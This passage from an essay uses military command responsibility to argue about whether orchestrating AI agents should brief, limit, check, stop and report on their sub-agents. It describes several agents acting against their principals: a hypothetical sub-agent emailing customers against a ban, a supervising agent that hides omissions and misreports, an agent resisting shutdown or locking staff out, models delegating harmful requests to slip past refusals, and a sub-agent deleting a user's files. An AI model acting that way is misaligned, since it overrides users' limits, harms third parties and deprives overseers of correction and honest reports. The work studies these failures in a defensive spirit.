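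That is a fair reason to take back a medal for leadership but a terrible reason to imprison anyone. It also makes the sanction a poor way to deal with negligence, because an officer who checked his patrols carefully loses the same medal as one who never checked. The sanction may also miss some of the people the inquiry considered most at fault. Brereton placed greater responsibility on the commanders of the home units in Australia, where the soldiers had learned their attitudes, than on those who led the task group in Afghanistan, and officers who stayed in Australia may have had no operational medal to lose. A later Lowy Institute commentary quotes Brereton's passage on the home units in urging the military's leaders to look at the report again.

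By late 2026 the commanders' position appears not to have changed. Contact's *Defence Minister Marles' updates on Brereton Report* (2024) listed four recommendations as on hold until a special investigator finishes his work, and there is no public record of an officer being charged with poor supervision. Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated living soldier, lost a defamation case in 2023 when a judge found, on the civil standard of proof, that he had taken part in murdering unarmed Afghans. He denies the killings. He lost his appeal in 2025. Prosecutors had charged one former soldier, Oliver Schulz, with murder by September 2024, and no criminal court appears to have convicted an Australian over a killing in Afghanistan.

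### Reaching the careless commander

In law, these national sanctions cover many commanders whom international courts cannot punish. American dereliction law is the broadest, because it requires neither a crime by a subordinate nor the commander's knowledge of one. In practice, nearly all the known cases followed a public scandal, the officer's own service decided whether to act, and the penalties were light. Nobody can count the careless commanders whose soldiers' crimes never became public, or who were quietly transferred instead of punished.

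The German offence would probably not have covered the Australian officers, because it requires a crime that the commander could have foreseen. Their weakness lay earlier, in routine oversight. *Mission Command Responsibility* (2025), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, says that a culture of silence had allowed the killings to persist and that the officers learned about each raid largely from the men who had carried it out. A service board could ask every returning commander how he had checked his patrols' reports independently of the patrols. He might have compared the number of people killed with the number of weapons found, sent somebody from outside the patrol to a sample of raids, or given interpreters a separate way to report. A commander with no answer would have neglected his duty whether or not anyone had committed a crime, and the board could reprimand him before the next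 deployment instead of revoking his medal ten years later.

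## Whether an AI agent should owe such duties for its sub-agents

Articles 86 and 87 concern persons. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, is neither a commander nor a superior, so the Protocol gives it no duties. Whether it should owe similar duties for the AI agents it creates is a question about how people should build and instruct software. The comparison is useful because an AI agent that delegates part of a task has much the same problem as the Australian officers, who learned about raids mainly from the patrols that carried them out.

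Human commanders who use AI keep all their duties. The law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026. Some governments see gaps in accountability and want new rules, while Russia and the United States, among others, think existing law is enough. A draft on autonomous weapons by government experts working under a United Nations weapons convention, CCW GGE (2025), says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and keeps such weapons within a responsible chain of human command, but it is not yet binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted in November that a review conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of responsibility in mixed teams of soldiers and AI systems, treats command responsibility as already setting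 clear requirements for them.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, come closest to connecting commanders' duties with AI sub-agents. They cite articles 86 and 87, and their list of risks for armed forces includes an AI system creating a sub-agent that exceeds its authority or keeps operating after the first system is lost. They propose registering every sub-agent under its creator, so that investigators could trace its acts to a named commander. They are promoting a system that includes this register, but they are right to trace responsibility to a person. Article 86(2) probably does not fit such a case well, because an AI system is not a subordinate who can commit a breach. The commander answers for her own decision to use it and for the people who operate it.

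### How one agent creates another

An AI agent built on a language model reads and produces text, and ordinary software treats some of the text it produces as commands, such as opening a file or sending an email. A command can also start another agent, called a sub-agent. The orchestrating agent writes a description of a task, and the software starts a fresh session of the same model or a different one, with that description as its instructions and access to a set of tools. The sub-agent works on its own and returns a result.

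*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of coding agents, found five that create sub-agents, each differently. In one design, the language model decides when to create a sub-agent, what to assign to it and when to collect the results. OpenCode instead offers fixed roles, such as planning or exploring, and uses software to limit which tools each role may use. Google's Gemini CLI gives a sub-agent a limited number of turns and a deadline, then one last turn to hand in whatever it has.

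The orchestrating agent usually sees little of its sub-agents' work. In *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal AI agents, it sends the sub-agent a prompt in ordinary language and receives only the result, not the reasoning behind it. This is deliberate, because keeping other agents' intermediate steps out of its context window lets it take on bigger jobs. But a commander who could give her guards only written orders, and received only a brief report afterwards, would have to take great care with the orders.

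### Three rules and a pile of unpaid bills

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to run its accounts. The finance director has barred it from contacting customers, because her staff do that and some customers are disputing their bills. The agent finds 240 overdue bills, creates a sub-agent and gives it only the goal "recover unpaid bills". The sub-agent, which has access to email, writes to all 240 customers within two hours and threatens to take several to court. By evening it reports that £38,000 has come in.

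Here, an agent "owes a duty" if people should build and instruct it to act in a certain way and can check afterwards whether it did. It "knows" something if the information is in the text it is working from. Neither term assumes that the agent has a conscience or can deserve blame.

| Rule | What the orchestrating agent must do | Does the accounts agent break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Not order a sub-agent to do what it may not do itself | No, because it never asked for emails |
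| Knowledge | Also not let a sub-agent do such a thing knowingly | Not until something it reads mentions the emails |
| Supervision | Also instruct the sub-agent, watch it and report | Yes, as soon as it passes on the goal without the ban |

Telling the sub-agent to collect the debt did not amount to ordering the emails, even though asking for payment is the obvious way to collect. The sub-agent could instead have looked for payments entered against the wrong account, or drawn up a list for the staff to telephone. If "order" covered everything a sub-agent might naturally do, the ordering rule would become a vague version of the supervision rule. The narrow ordering rule is still worth having because it stops an agent from deliberately using a sub-agent to get round a ban.

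The knowledge rule has a weakness that delegates overlooked in May 1976, when several of them wanted only actual knowledge to count. An agent that receives only results will rarely know what its sub-agents did, and developers could keep it that way by shortening the results further. The final wording of article 86(2) would do better, because it also covers information that should have led a superior to conclude that a subordinate was committing a breach or was going to. Customers who have ignored their bills for months do not suddenly pay £38,000 in an afternoon for no reason, so an agent that sees that figure should question it, as N1466 questioned the figures of nine dead and three weapons. By then the emails have been sent, so the rule can only protect customers from the next batch.

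Only the supervision rule applies before the harm. In this case, the orchestrating agent must add a sentence to the brief telling the sub-agent not to contact customers directly or through anyone else, check the sub-agent's first few actions, and tell the finance director if something has gone wrong. Even if the sub-agent then sent the emails, the orchestrating agent would have complied with the rule, just as a commander's measures can be "necessary" in the ICTY's sense and still fail.

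### The case for positive duties

A rule of abstention covers only what the orchestrating agent says, but most of the harm in delegation comes from what the sub-agent decides for itself, and vague goals leave it more to decide. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, explains the danger with an idea from management research, that people who accept an authority carry out a range of its instructions without much thought. In current AI models, this range covers any request that does not clearly break a safety rule. "Recover unpaid bills" breaks none, so the sub-agent has no reason to object or ask questions, and neither would any further agent it passed the job to.

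A human clerk given the same instruction of five words or fewer would probably have known not to write to the customers in dispute, because she would have heard about the disputes from colleagues. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that delegation between people depends on professional training, unwritten knowledge of the organisation, and conversations in which a manager notices a misunderstanding. They say an AI agent has no reliable substitute for these, so people have to spell out their reasons and limits beforehand. This seems slightly overstated, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about debt collection and may well be more accurate on the general law than the clerk. But it has no information about this wholesaler's disputes unless somebody supplies it, and here only another AI agent was in a position to do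 so.

The oldest argument comes from research on whether people can correct an AI system. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to change it or shut it down. The system should also repair safety measures that break, or at least notify the programmers. It must preserve their ability to correct it even as it builds new systems, so it may create only agents that are also corrigible. The requirement to repair or notify resembles article 87's duty to report. The requirement for new agents goes further than the article's duty to instruct, since it concerns what the new agent will do and not just what it has been told.

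They also showed that this property does not pass on by itself. Imagine an agent with a shutdown button. It scores its actions by a measure N in normal operation and by a measure S, which rewards shutting down, once someone has pressed the button. If a press would lower its score, it has a reason to prevent one, and if a press would raise its score, it has a reason to provoke one. A proposed remedy is to make it indifferent by adding a correction to its score after a press:

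f(a) = E[N | button not pressed; a] − E[S | button pressed; a]

Here *a* is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and E is the expected value. With the correction, the agent expects a score of E[N | button not pressed; a] whether or not someone presses the button. It will shut down when someone does, because the correction is fixed by then and S rewards shutting down. But S no longer affects the agent's earlier choices.

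Suppose this agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery stop when someone presses the stop button takes slightly more programming effort. The ability to stop matters only after a press, and the agent gives no weight beforehand to anything that matters only then. So it leaves that ability out, however little effort this saves and however dangerous the machinery is. An agent that obeys every order to stop can therefore still have no reason to build sub-agents that obey such orders.

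This result concerns idealised agents that maximise a score. Developers do not build today's language-model agents that way, so it does not predict how those agents will behave. But it does refute the assumption that a well-behaved agent can be relied on to create well-behaved sub-agents. *Human Control* (2023) reported that no algorithm developed by then met all the criteria set out in 2015. Two later papers made progress. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an agent's goal to penalise creating an uncorrectable agent, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts an upper limit on the chance of a safety violation, even for agents that create others. This work is still some way from practical use. The first paper assumes a known list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents, and nobody has such a list for briefs written in plain English.

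*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes the American law on people who act for others, which raises similar questions. An agent may normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes that his principal, the person he acts for, consents. He may also do so in an emergency if he cannot reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. An agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Kolt asks when an AI agent should have this power, and whether a sub-agent should disclose information only to the agent that created it or also to the human at the top, who usually knows much less. He doubts that existing law can fully answer these questions.

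For the wholesaler, a reasonable answer to the first question is that the agent could delegate the sorting of payments without asking, but could not pass on the power to contact customers, which it never had. Article 87 suggests an answer on disclosure, because it has commanders report to "competent authorities" and not simply to the next superior. If the sub-agent finds the ban in the company's files after ten emails, it should be able to tell the finance director as well as the agent that left the ban out.

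People expect similar things of a human boss. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) lists educating subordinates and taking responsibility for hard decisions as part of a superior's role. That alone is a weak reason to demand the same of software, since people also expect a boss to show appreciation, and that expectation doesn't clearly apply to an AI agent and its sub-agents.

### Whose duty it is

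Many lawyers would reply that the duty belongs to developers and to the organisations that deploy agents. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an AI agent has no legal personality and cannot have a guilty mind. In one of his scenarios, which resembles the wholesaler's, a user sets a lawful goal, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime. Krook would hold users, developers and any people the agent hired liable, and finds it impractical to hold the agent itself responsible.

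*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) uses promise theory, a way of modelling cooperation between independent parts of a system, in which no agent can promise anything on behalf of another. Each autonomous agent answers for its own choices, so the sub-agent that accepted the goal answers for choosing the emails, and the owner of the agents has the ultimate responsibility. Burgess still makes the coordinating agent responsible for shielding users from harm and for cleaning up any mess that affects third parties, here the wholesaler's customers.

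Krook and Burgess are right that liability should end with people, because a company could otherwise use its agent's duties as an excuse. Air Canada tried something like this when it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether the law should make the person behind an orchestrating agent strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, for all the agent's sub-agents.

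Article 87 already separates liability from conduct, however, by binding states to require certain conduct of their commanders. A deployer could similarly carry the legal duty and discharge part of it by requiring its agent to brief and check sub-agents. The finance director cannot do this herself, because she does not know that the sub-agent exists. Baum and colleagues think a principal should set rules, values and conditions for handing a matter back before an agent starts work, and should answer for the outcome even without fault because she had that opportunity. On this view the finance director would be responsible, since she could have said that the ban covered anyone the agent used. But her rules protect nobody if the first agent does not pass them on.

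Burgess's principle is also compatible with supervision. The orchestrating agent can promise to pass on the ban and check the outgoing mail, though not that the sub-agent will obey. Passing on the ban and checking the mail are the agent's own acts, just as briefings and checks are a commander's.

Tomašev and colleagues would go further and not let an agent excuse itself by blaming its subcontractors. If A delegates to B and B to C, B must check C's work and answer to A for it. For long chains, they propose points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything done below it or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. An AI agent has no money, so accepting liability means nothing unless a company will pay. Stopping to ask is useful even without such a company.

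### Punishment and technical limits

Threats of fines or prison will not work on sub-agents because, as Kolt explains, AI agents do not by default value money or freedom. Giving them these interests could make things worse, because an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

This removes most of the point of article 86 for AI agents, but much less of article 87. Orders, training and reports do not depend on the threat of punishment, and Corn doubts that the threat has much effect on soldiers under fire either. Kolt himself observes that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation, which is an argument for better instructions. Article 87's provision for "disciplinary or penal action" does lose its point. An orchestrating agent can stop the sub-agent, keep the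 record of what it did and tell a person who can change the system. Punishing one sub-agent does not teach the next one anything, so the instructions each one receives matter more.

Engineers may answer that sub-agents need no instruction if they inherit technical limits. If the accounts agent cannot send email, and no sub-agent can have more access than its creator, then no sub-agent can email a customer, whatever its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues want each delegation to carry only the access that the sub-task needs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the same, and also recommends checking authority again at every sensitive action. Where a technical limit is possible, it is better than an instruction, because a sub-agent can misread an instruction.

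"Do not contact customers" is hard to enforce through software because it forbids an act, and software mostly controls access to things. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that limiting the resources an agent can reach is more tractable than limiting everything it can do. A sub-agent without email might switch on automatic reminders in the payment system or add a threat to the next invoice. It might even hire someone to knock on a debtor's door. Krook describes a website, RentAHuman, where AI agents post jobs for people, including one to bring a Pepsi to a man outside a club in Barcelona. Removing email altogether would also stop the sub-agent from doing its job if it has a good reason to email the wholesaler's own staff.

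Someone also has to set the sub-agents' limits. If the orchestrating agent picks their tools, it has a positive duty to pick no more than they need, because an agent that only had to avoid giving bad orders could hand over every tool it had. Tomašev and colleagues suggest controlling separately which permissions an agent may grant, because an agent may be able to use a tool safely without being able to judge who else can.

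Finally, limits on access do not make a sub-agent stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case where someone shuts down a supervisor but its sub-agents keep running, with no one monitoring or controlling them. The accounts agent's emails could keep arriving for days after the finance director had switched it off. So the stop signal has to pass down the chain, as Soares and colleagues wanted, and the software should probably do this automatically rather than rely on the orchestrating agent.

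### A supervisor that cannot be trusted

A misaligned agent, one that pursues a goal its principal does not share, will not report itself. If the accounts agent puts raising the amount recovered first, it may deliberately leave out the ban and then tell the finance director that all is well. Cassese found a similar gap in the American draft in 1976, because duties on commanders do little about crimes that the highest authority has decided on. Having another AI agent monitor the first helps only partly. Kolt warns that monitoring agents face the same risks and that people may rely on them too much. If both agents run on the same model, they may well share the same fault.

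This objection is true, but it doesn't justify abstention. An agent that ignores a rule to report is unlikely to respect a rule against giving forbidden orders. The objection does show that supervision by an AI agent cannot be the only check, and that a reassuring report from an untrustworthy agent may be worse than no report. The Bosnian 3rd Corps learned nothing about the Zenica Music School by asking the brigade that ran it. The finance director needs a source that the accounts agent cannot edit, such as the mail server's log, and sub-agents need a way to reach a person directly. Positive duties are meant to address a different failure, in which an agent intends to follow its instructions but writes a careless brief.

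### Supervision that turns into control

The most worrying objection is that a duty to prevent harm has no natural end. Suppose the finance director, furious about the emails, tells the agent to make sure that no sub-agent ever contacts a customer again. To carry out this instruction, the agent could write better briefs, but it could also read all the company's outgoing mail, lock the staff out of the mail server and create more sub-agents to watch the others. It might even resist being switched off, since nobody would then be watching the sub-agents.

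Soares and colleagues noted in a footnote that an agent told to pass on its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might devote a great deal of its resources to checking repeatedly that it could still shut down. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) found a milder version of this problem in a model of an agent that makes petrol cars and can build a second assembly line run by a sub-agent. One design of the agent correctly avoided building a sub-agent that nobody could stop, but it also gained a weak incentive to lobby. A positive duty can thus give an agent a small incentive to influence the people it answers to.

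The Protocol's limits on a commander's duties answer most of the objection, though one limit needs changing for AI agents.

Article 86 requires only feasible measures. This limits what a captain must do, because she has one radio and needs to sleep. An AI agent can read ten thousand emails quickly, so the word "feasible" limits an agent's duty less as the agent becomes more capable. The Bemba appeal ruling is more helpful because it lets a commander choose the least disruptive measure likely to work. Under that test, the accounts agent should add a sentence to its brief before it considers reading anyone's mail.

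The measures must also be within the superior's power, but the human test of power is the wrong one for AI agents. The tribunals looked at a commander's material powers as well as his formal authority. If an AI agent had to use every power it could in fact exercise, it would have to use a password that somebody had left in a shared file. For an AI agent, "power" should mean only the authority that its principal has given it, and it should not seek more in order to supervise better. The agent will therefore sometimes have to let harm happen that it could have prevented. That is a real drawback, but probably worth accepting while people have no good way to tell a conscientious agent from an ambitious one.

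Article 87 makes commanders' duty to teach "commensurate with their level of responsibility", and this limit carries over easily to AI agents. An orchestrating agent should answer for the sub-agents it created, on the task it gave them, but not for other agents or the company's staff. *Overlaying Governance* includes a form of delegation that can be passed down only a fixed number of steps. Such a cap would also prevent an endless chain of agents supervising other agents.

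The duty to report upward does the most to keep supervision from becoming control, because it gives the agent something to do when it has no authority to act itself. Like the captain who cannot arrest another unit's interrogators, an agent that finds somebody else's sub-agent emailing customers should tell a person and leave that sub-agent alone. It can stop its own sub-agent, since it had the authority to start it. Reporting also avoids the problem the judges faced over Orašac, where they had to consider whether a general must attack men who would not obey him, a kind of duty that no orchestrating agent should have.

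An agent can use reports to pressure the people who receive them. If it has an interest in the answer, it could exaggerate, or raise the matter every ten minutes until the finance director gave in. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. A report should therefore state what happened and what the agent has already stopped, and the agent should not repeat it unless something changes.

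When nobody answers, the accounts agent can stop its sub-agent and wait until morning, because the bill can be paid later. But Soares and colleagues pointed out that an agent in charge of heavy machinery might endanger people nearby by halting everything at once. For such work, the people who deploy the agent have to decide beforehand what a safe stop is and who will be awake to take the call.

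## What the duties would require of an AI agent that delegates

A rule that an orchestrating agent must instruct its sub-agents, watch them and report is too vague to build into software. The wholesaler's accounts agent, which put a sub-agent to work on 240 overdue bills, needs definite steps. It has to decide whether to delegate, write the brief, limit the sub-agent's access, require reports, check the work, stop the sub-agent if necessary, and tell the finance director. Commanders rarely have a real choice about whether to delegate, since a captain cannot guard forty prisoners alone, but an AI agent can often do the whole job itself.

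### Whether to delegate at all

In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends parallel sub-agents for complex tasks that divide into independent parts, such as exploring and documenting a large program. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a paper on AI agents for long research tasks, adds tasks that need more information than one agent's context window can hold. The 240 bills are independent, but one agent could probably work through them in an evening, so delegating would only save time.

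Delegating also has a drawback. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user kept certain actions for herself. In one task, the agents had to check pending payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but could not issue any payment before she approved. The agents always had access to the tools for the forbidden actions, and nobody tried to trick them. The researchers ran the tasks with one agent, with networks of equals that passed work to one another, and with agents under one to three layers of supervisors. The table gives averages for five models.

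| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks in which an agent took a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85% | 0.4% |
| Network of equals | 86% | 0.7% |
| One layer of supervisors | 94% | 2.7% |
| Two layers | 98% | 11.7% |
| Three layers | 99% | 19.8% |

The first layer of supervisors raised completion by about nine points. The third layer added less than half a point, and forbidden actions occurred in eight more tasks out of every hundred. Nearly all of these actions were irreversible, so leaving the task unfinished would usually have been less harmful. Deeper hierarchies also involved more hand-offs and more tool use, so depth alone may not explain the increase in forbidden actions. The number of agents probably doesn't explain it either, because networks of equals with just as many workers took forbidden actions in under 1% of tasks.

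A model can also refuse harmful requests less often when it has a subordinate. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan et al., 2026) tested six models on 49 requests for harmful help, first alone and then with a subordinate copy of the same model. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 41% of the requests alone but only 10% when it could delegate, and it delegated 65% of them with the harmful purpose intact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more often with a subordinate. The paper reports that four models refused less often when they could delegate, but its own figures show three.

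Having a subordinate may not explain the whole difference, because the delegating models had a deadline or similar pressure in their instructions and the lone models apparently did not. The researchers also counted a subordinate as complying in full whenever it carried out the instruction it received. GPT-5 usually removed the harmful part before passing a request on, so some of the 37% that its subordinates completed may have been harmless work. The result for DeepSeek is harder to discount. A sensible rule is that an agent should not delegate anything it would refuse to do itself.

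An agent may also hand its whole task to a sub-agent, which hands it on again, so that several agents are running but none is doing the task. *LCM* (2026) describes a simple guard that requires a sub-agent creating another to state which part of the work it is handing over and which part it will still do. It reports no runaway chains in tests.

A company could avoid all these problems by forbidding sub-agents, but *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026) opposes such bans. A ban can backfire if an agent that can't pass on limited access shares its own password instead, because the logs then don't show which agent did what.

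### Writing the brief

Xu and colleagues also had another AI model read the transcripts and judge whether the user's main limit had reached the agent doing the work. More than seven in ten losses happened at the first hand-off, where the lead agent restates the task. In runs led by GPT-5.6 Sol, the limit was lost or weakened in 45% of tasks, although the user had always stated it explicitly.

The obvious remedy is to copy the principal's limits word for word. A copied sentence cannot drift, but it may puzzle a sub-agent that does not know who "my staff" are. The accounts agent can quote the limit and then explain it. Its brief, which needs the same kind of detail as the captain's orders in the village, might contain this:

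- Find out which of the 240 bills on the attached list customers have already paid under another account or reference. Mark each one "paid", "not paid" or "unsure".
- Do not contact customers, directly or through any person, program or automatic reminder. The finance director set this limit because some customers dispute their bills. Only she can lift it.
- You can read the ledger and the bank statements. You cannot change either.
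- Do not create sub-agents.
- Report at once if a tool refuses you something you need, if you find signs of fraud, or if you have done anything this brief forbids.
- Give the entry number of every payment you match, and list the bills you did not check.
- If the accounts agent does not answer, write to the finance director.

The accounts agent should then ask the sub-agent to state the limits and its first three actions before it starts. This check, which the army calls a back-brief, takes a few seconds.

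Vague briefs cause ordinary failures as well as forbidden actions. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues read transcripts from several popular systems and attributed roughly two-fifths of the failures to how designers had specified the task and the agents' roles, about a third to agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another, and over a fifth to missing or faulty checks. The models were older than today's, so the overall failure rates are probably out of date, but these proportions are still a reason to write briefs carefully.

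A brief can also contain limits or permissions that nobody gave. An agent that runs out of room on a long job hands off to itself by writing a summary from which a fresh copy continues. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave two models artificial tasks with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do, and checked each summary against it. The summaries contained false restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of cases, and false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers that confirmed these cases looked only at summaries that a set of rules had flagged.

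The false permissions did more damage. Chu replaced them with neutral text and reran the successor from the same point, which cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set of 48 runs, they fell less, from 17 to 11. Many of the false restrictions came from a vague sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval." A version that explained where such requirements come from cut false restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks, and the agents still asked for the approvals they needed. This is why the sample brief names the person who set the limit.

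A sub-agent may break a limit even when it has received it. Under three layers of supervisors, Qwen3.7 Plus took a forbidden action in a third of Xu's tasks, while the AI reader found the main limit lost or weakened in only about 1%. The reader may have missed some losses, because it tracked one limit per task and users had usually reserved about three actions, but in a comparison with human judges it caught five losses in six. Many of the sub-agents that took forbidden actions had therefore probably received the limit, which is a good reason for a delegating agent to do more than state the limits in its brief.

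### Thirty hand-offs

Small error rates add up when an agent delegates a lot. If an orchestrating agent starts ten separate chains of three hand-offs each, and each hand-off independently has a 95% chance of keeping a limit, the chance that all thirty keep it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If somebody also checks each brief against the original limits and repairs nine omissions in ten, each hand-off fails only 0.5% of the time, and the chance that all thirty keep the limit rises to 0.995³⁰, or about 86%.

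| Assumed arrangement | Chance that the limit survives every hand-off |
|---|---|
| Ten chains of three, no checks | 21% |
| Ten chains of one, no checks | 60% |
| Ten chains of three, checks catch nine in ten | 86% |
| Ten chains of one, checks catch nine in ten | 95% |

Under these assumptions, checking helps more than shortening the chains, and doing both helps most. Thirty unchecked hand-offs would reach 95% only if each succeeded about 99.8% of the time.

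The assumption of independence is the weakest one. If one first brief serves all ten chains, only 21 briefs have to be right instead of 30, and the unchecked figure rises to about 34%. But an omission in the shared brief then reaches all ten chains, so that brief deserves the most careful check. If the checker and the writer run on the same model, the checker may also miss what the writer missed, and nine in ten would then be too optimistic.

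Losing a limit makes harm possible but does not always lead to it. GPT-5.6 Sol often lost the limit but took a forbidden action in at most 1.5% of tasks under any arrangement, apparently because the sub-agents held back on their own.

### Granting access

Duncan Grazier, a software developer, gave his AI agents two written rules. One told them not to put comments in the code, and seven weeks later he found about 1,200 new ones. The other told them never to merge a change into the main version of the program, but an agent merged one on 24 September. Four days later he removed the agents' permission to merge on the server, and *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) reports that no agent has merged a change since. This is one person's project, but it offers a clear comparison of an instruction with a technical limit.

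The orchestrating agent seems the natural choice to decide what each sub-agent may do. Xu and colleagues compared this design with an alternative. In the first design, each agent passed its permissions to the next and could tighten but never loosen them, much as authority passes down a chain of command. In the second, a separate AI agent read the user's original request and wrote a rule for every tool, and software checked each attempted action against those rules, regardless of what the agents had told one another.

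Passing permissions down the chain stopped every forbidden action. It also blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the task needed and cut completion by as much as 36 points, because supervisors could not foresee what their sub-agents would need and set permissions too tightly. Checking actions against the original request let some forbidden actions through, but it blocked at most 3.5% of needed actions and changed completion by at most 4.5 points. The test software automatically approved any action that required the user's confirmation, so a real person might have caught some of the forbidden actions.

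An agent should still grant no more access than the task needs, but the orchestrating agent seems to be a poor judge of that need. For the wholesaler, software should derive the limits from the finance director's own instructions, and the accounts agent should only be able to ask for more. Access that is too narrow quickly leads to refused actions, but excess access may go unnoticed until a sub-agent uses it. In July 2026 a user asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of his home directory. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the request had not authorised.

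The risk of violations also depends on the sub-agent's model. Companies often save money by having a strong model direct cheaper ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol directed copies of itself under supervisors, the agents took forbidden actions in 1.0% of tasks, compared with 24.9% when it directed the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. A cheaper sub-agent therefore needs narrower access, just as a captain would not leave new recruits alone with prisoners.

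*Overlaying Governance* describes two further limits that would suit the wholesaler. Access can expire at a set time, so the sub-agent's view of the ledger could end at six in the evening. Some actions can require several approvers, so writing off a bill could need approval from both the accounts agent and one of the director's staff.

### Requiring reports

The captain told her soldiers to report what they could see, such as injuries and shots, instead of "breaches". A sub-agent should similarly report every action it was refused, every action it cannot undo, any instructions it found in a document, and any part of the task it left out. Omissions are the easiest to forget and the hardest to verify, since a sub-agent can hide poor work by handing in something that looks finished.

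An open refusal is far more useful to an orchestrating agent than a bad result that looks complete, because after a refusal the agent can give the job to someone else or ask the principal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, allows a model to decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but requires it to make clear that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". An orchestrating agent can put the same rule in every brief and should accept a refusal without pressing the sub-agent to try anyway.

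Training may make such reports more honest. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate report after each answer on any instructions it had broken, and rewarded the report only for honesty. In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke a rule and then failed to admit it in about 4% of cases on average. This is encouraging, but an agent that hides a fault for its own reasons may be the least likely to confess. There seems to be much less evidence on whether agents report other agents' errors.

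### Checking the work

The accounts agent can check each action before it takes effect or check the results afterwards. Checking beforehand is slower, but it is the only check that helps when an action is irreversible. For a list of matched payments, the agent can wait until the end and inspect a sample, as long as the sub-agent gave an entry number for each match. Ordinary software can do some of this checking better than any language model, such as testing whether the amounts agree.

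It is hard to find out later which agent made a mistake. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), gave language models the transcripts of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but a check at each hand-off avoids the problem, because the error is then in the work just handed over.

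An orchestrating agent that skips its checks tends to pass on its sub-agents' reports almost unchanged. If a finance director asks how it knows that 31 customers have already paid, and it answers only that the sub-agent said so, it has failed to check. The commanders in the Afghan case relied on the patrols' own reports in much the same way.

### Stopping and revoking

Ending a sub-agent's authority and ending its operation are separate acts. Dias Ferreira (2026) points out in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that different parties can hold the two powers. When a software company runs an agent for a customer, for example, the customer can withdraw the agent's authority and the company can switch it off.

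If the wholesaler's accounts agent withdraws the sub-agent's access to the mail system, the sub-agent may go on working with data it has already copied. If the accounts agent ends the sub-agent's session, queued messages may still go out, and a password it passed on may still work. The accounts agent should withdraw access first, because the mail system can enforce that even if the sub-agent does not respond. Then it should end the session and clear the queue. An expiry time is a useful fallback in case the accounts agent has failed.

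A lieutenant colonel who takes a platoon off guard duty leaves a gap elsewhere, and a captain who loses his company may lose his career. Stopping a sub-agent does very little harm, since a replacement can start within seconds, so the threshold for doing it should be much lower. One breach of a stated limit is enough. The replacement should get a different brief, because with the same one it will probably do the same thing.

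Stopping a sub-agent halfway through a job can also do harm. If the sub-agent had been moving payments between accounts, the ledger might be left partly corrected, with nobody sure which entries had been changed. Another argument for read-only access is that it makes a sub-agent safe to stop at any moment.

### Telling the principal

An agent can tell the finance director about a problem immediately, include it in a report at the end of the day, or deal with it alone. Reporting every problem immediately protects the agent but wears her out. Anthropic's constitution lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. Tomašev and colleagues note that designers have built systems in which a person reviews delegated work at set points, but that making them effective is not easy.

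When an agent should report an event depends on the situation as well as the event, so a fixed ranking of event types would sometimes give the wrong order. Dias Ferreira imagines an assistant that notices a critical warning from a system at work, messages about a school event, and a health alert because its user has not moved for hours. The work warning comes first, unless the school messages say that a child is on the way to hospital.

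A few cases are still clear enough for a fixed rule. The agent should tell its principal immediately if any agent has broken one of her limits, if something irreversible has happened by mistake, or if the problem affects people outside the company. The message should be short enough to act on, for instance: "At 14:05 a sub-agent emailed three customers, against your instruction. Its access ended at 14:07, and the other 237 customers have not been emailed. Should your staff call the three?" Other problems can wait for the daily report. This step has failed if the director learns about the emails from an angry customer, or if she approves forty requests in a minute, which is too fast to consider them.

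### What developers ask of their models

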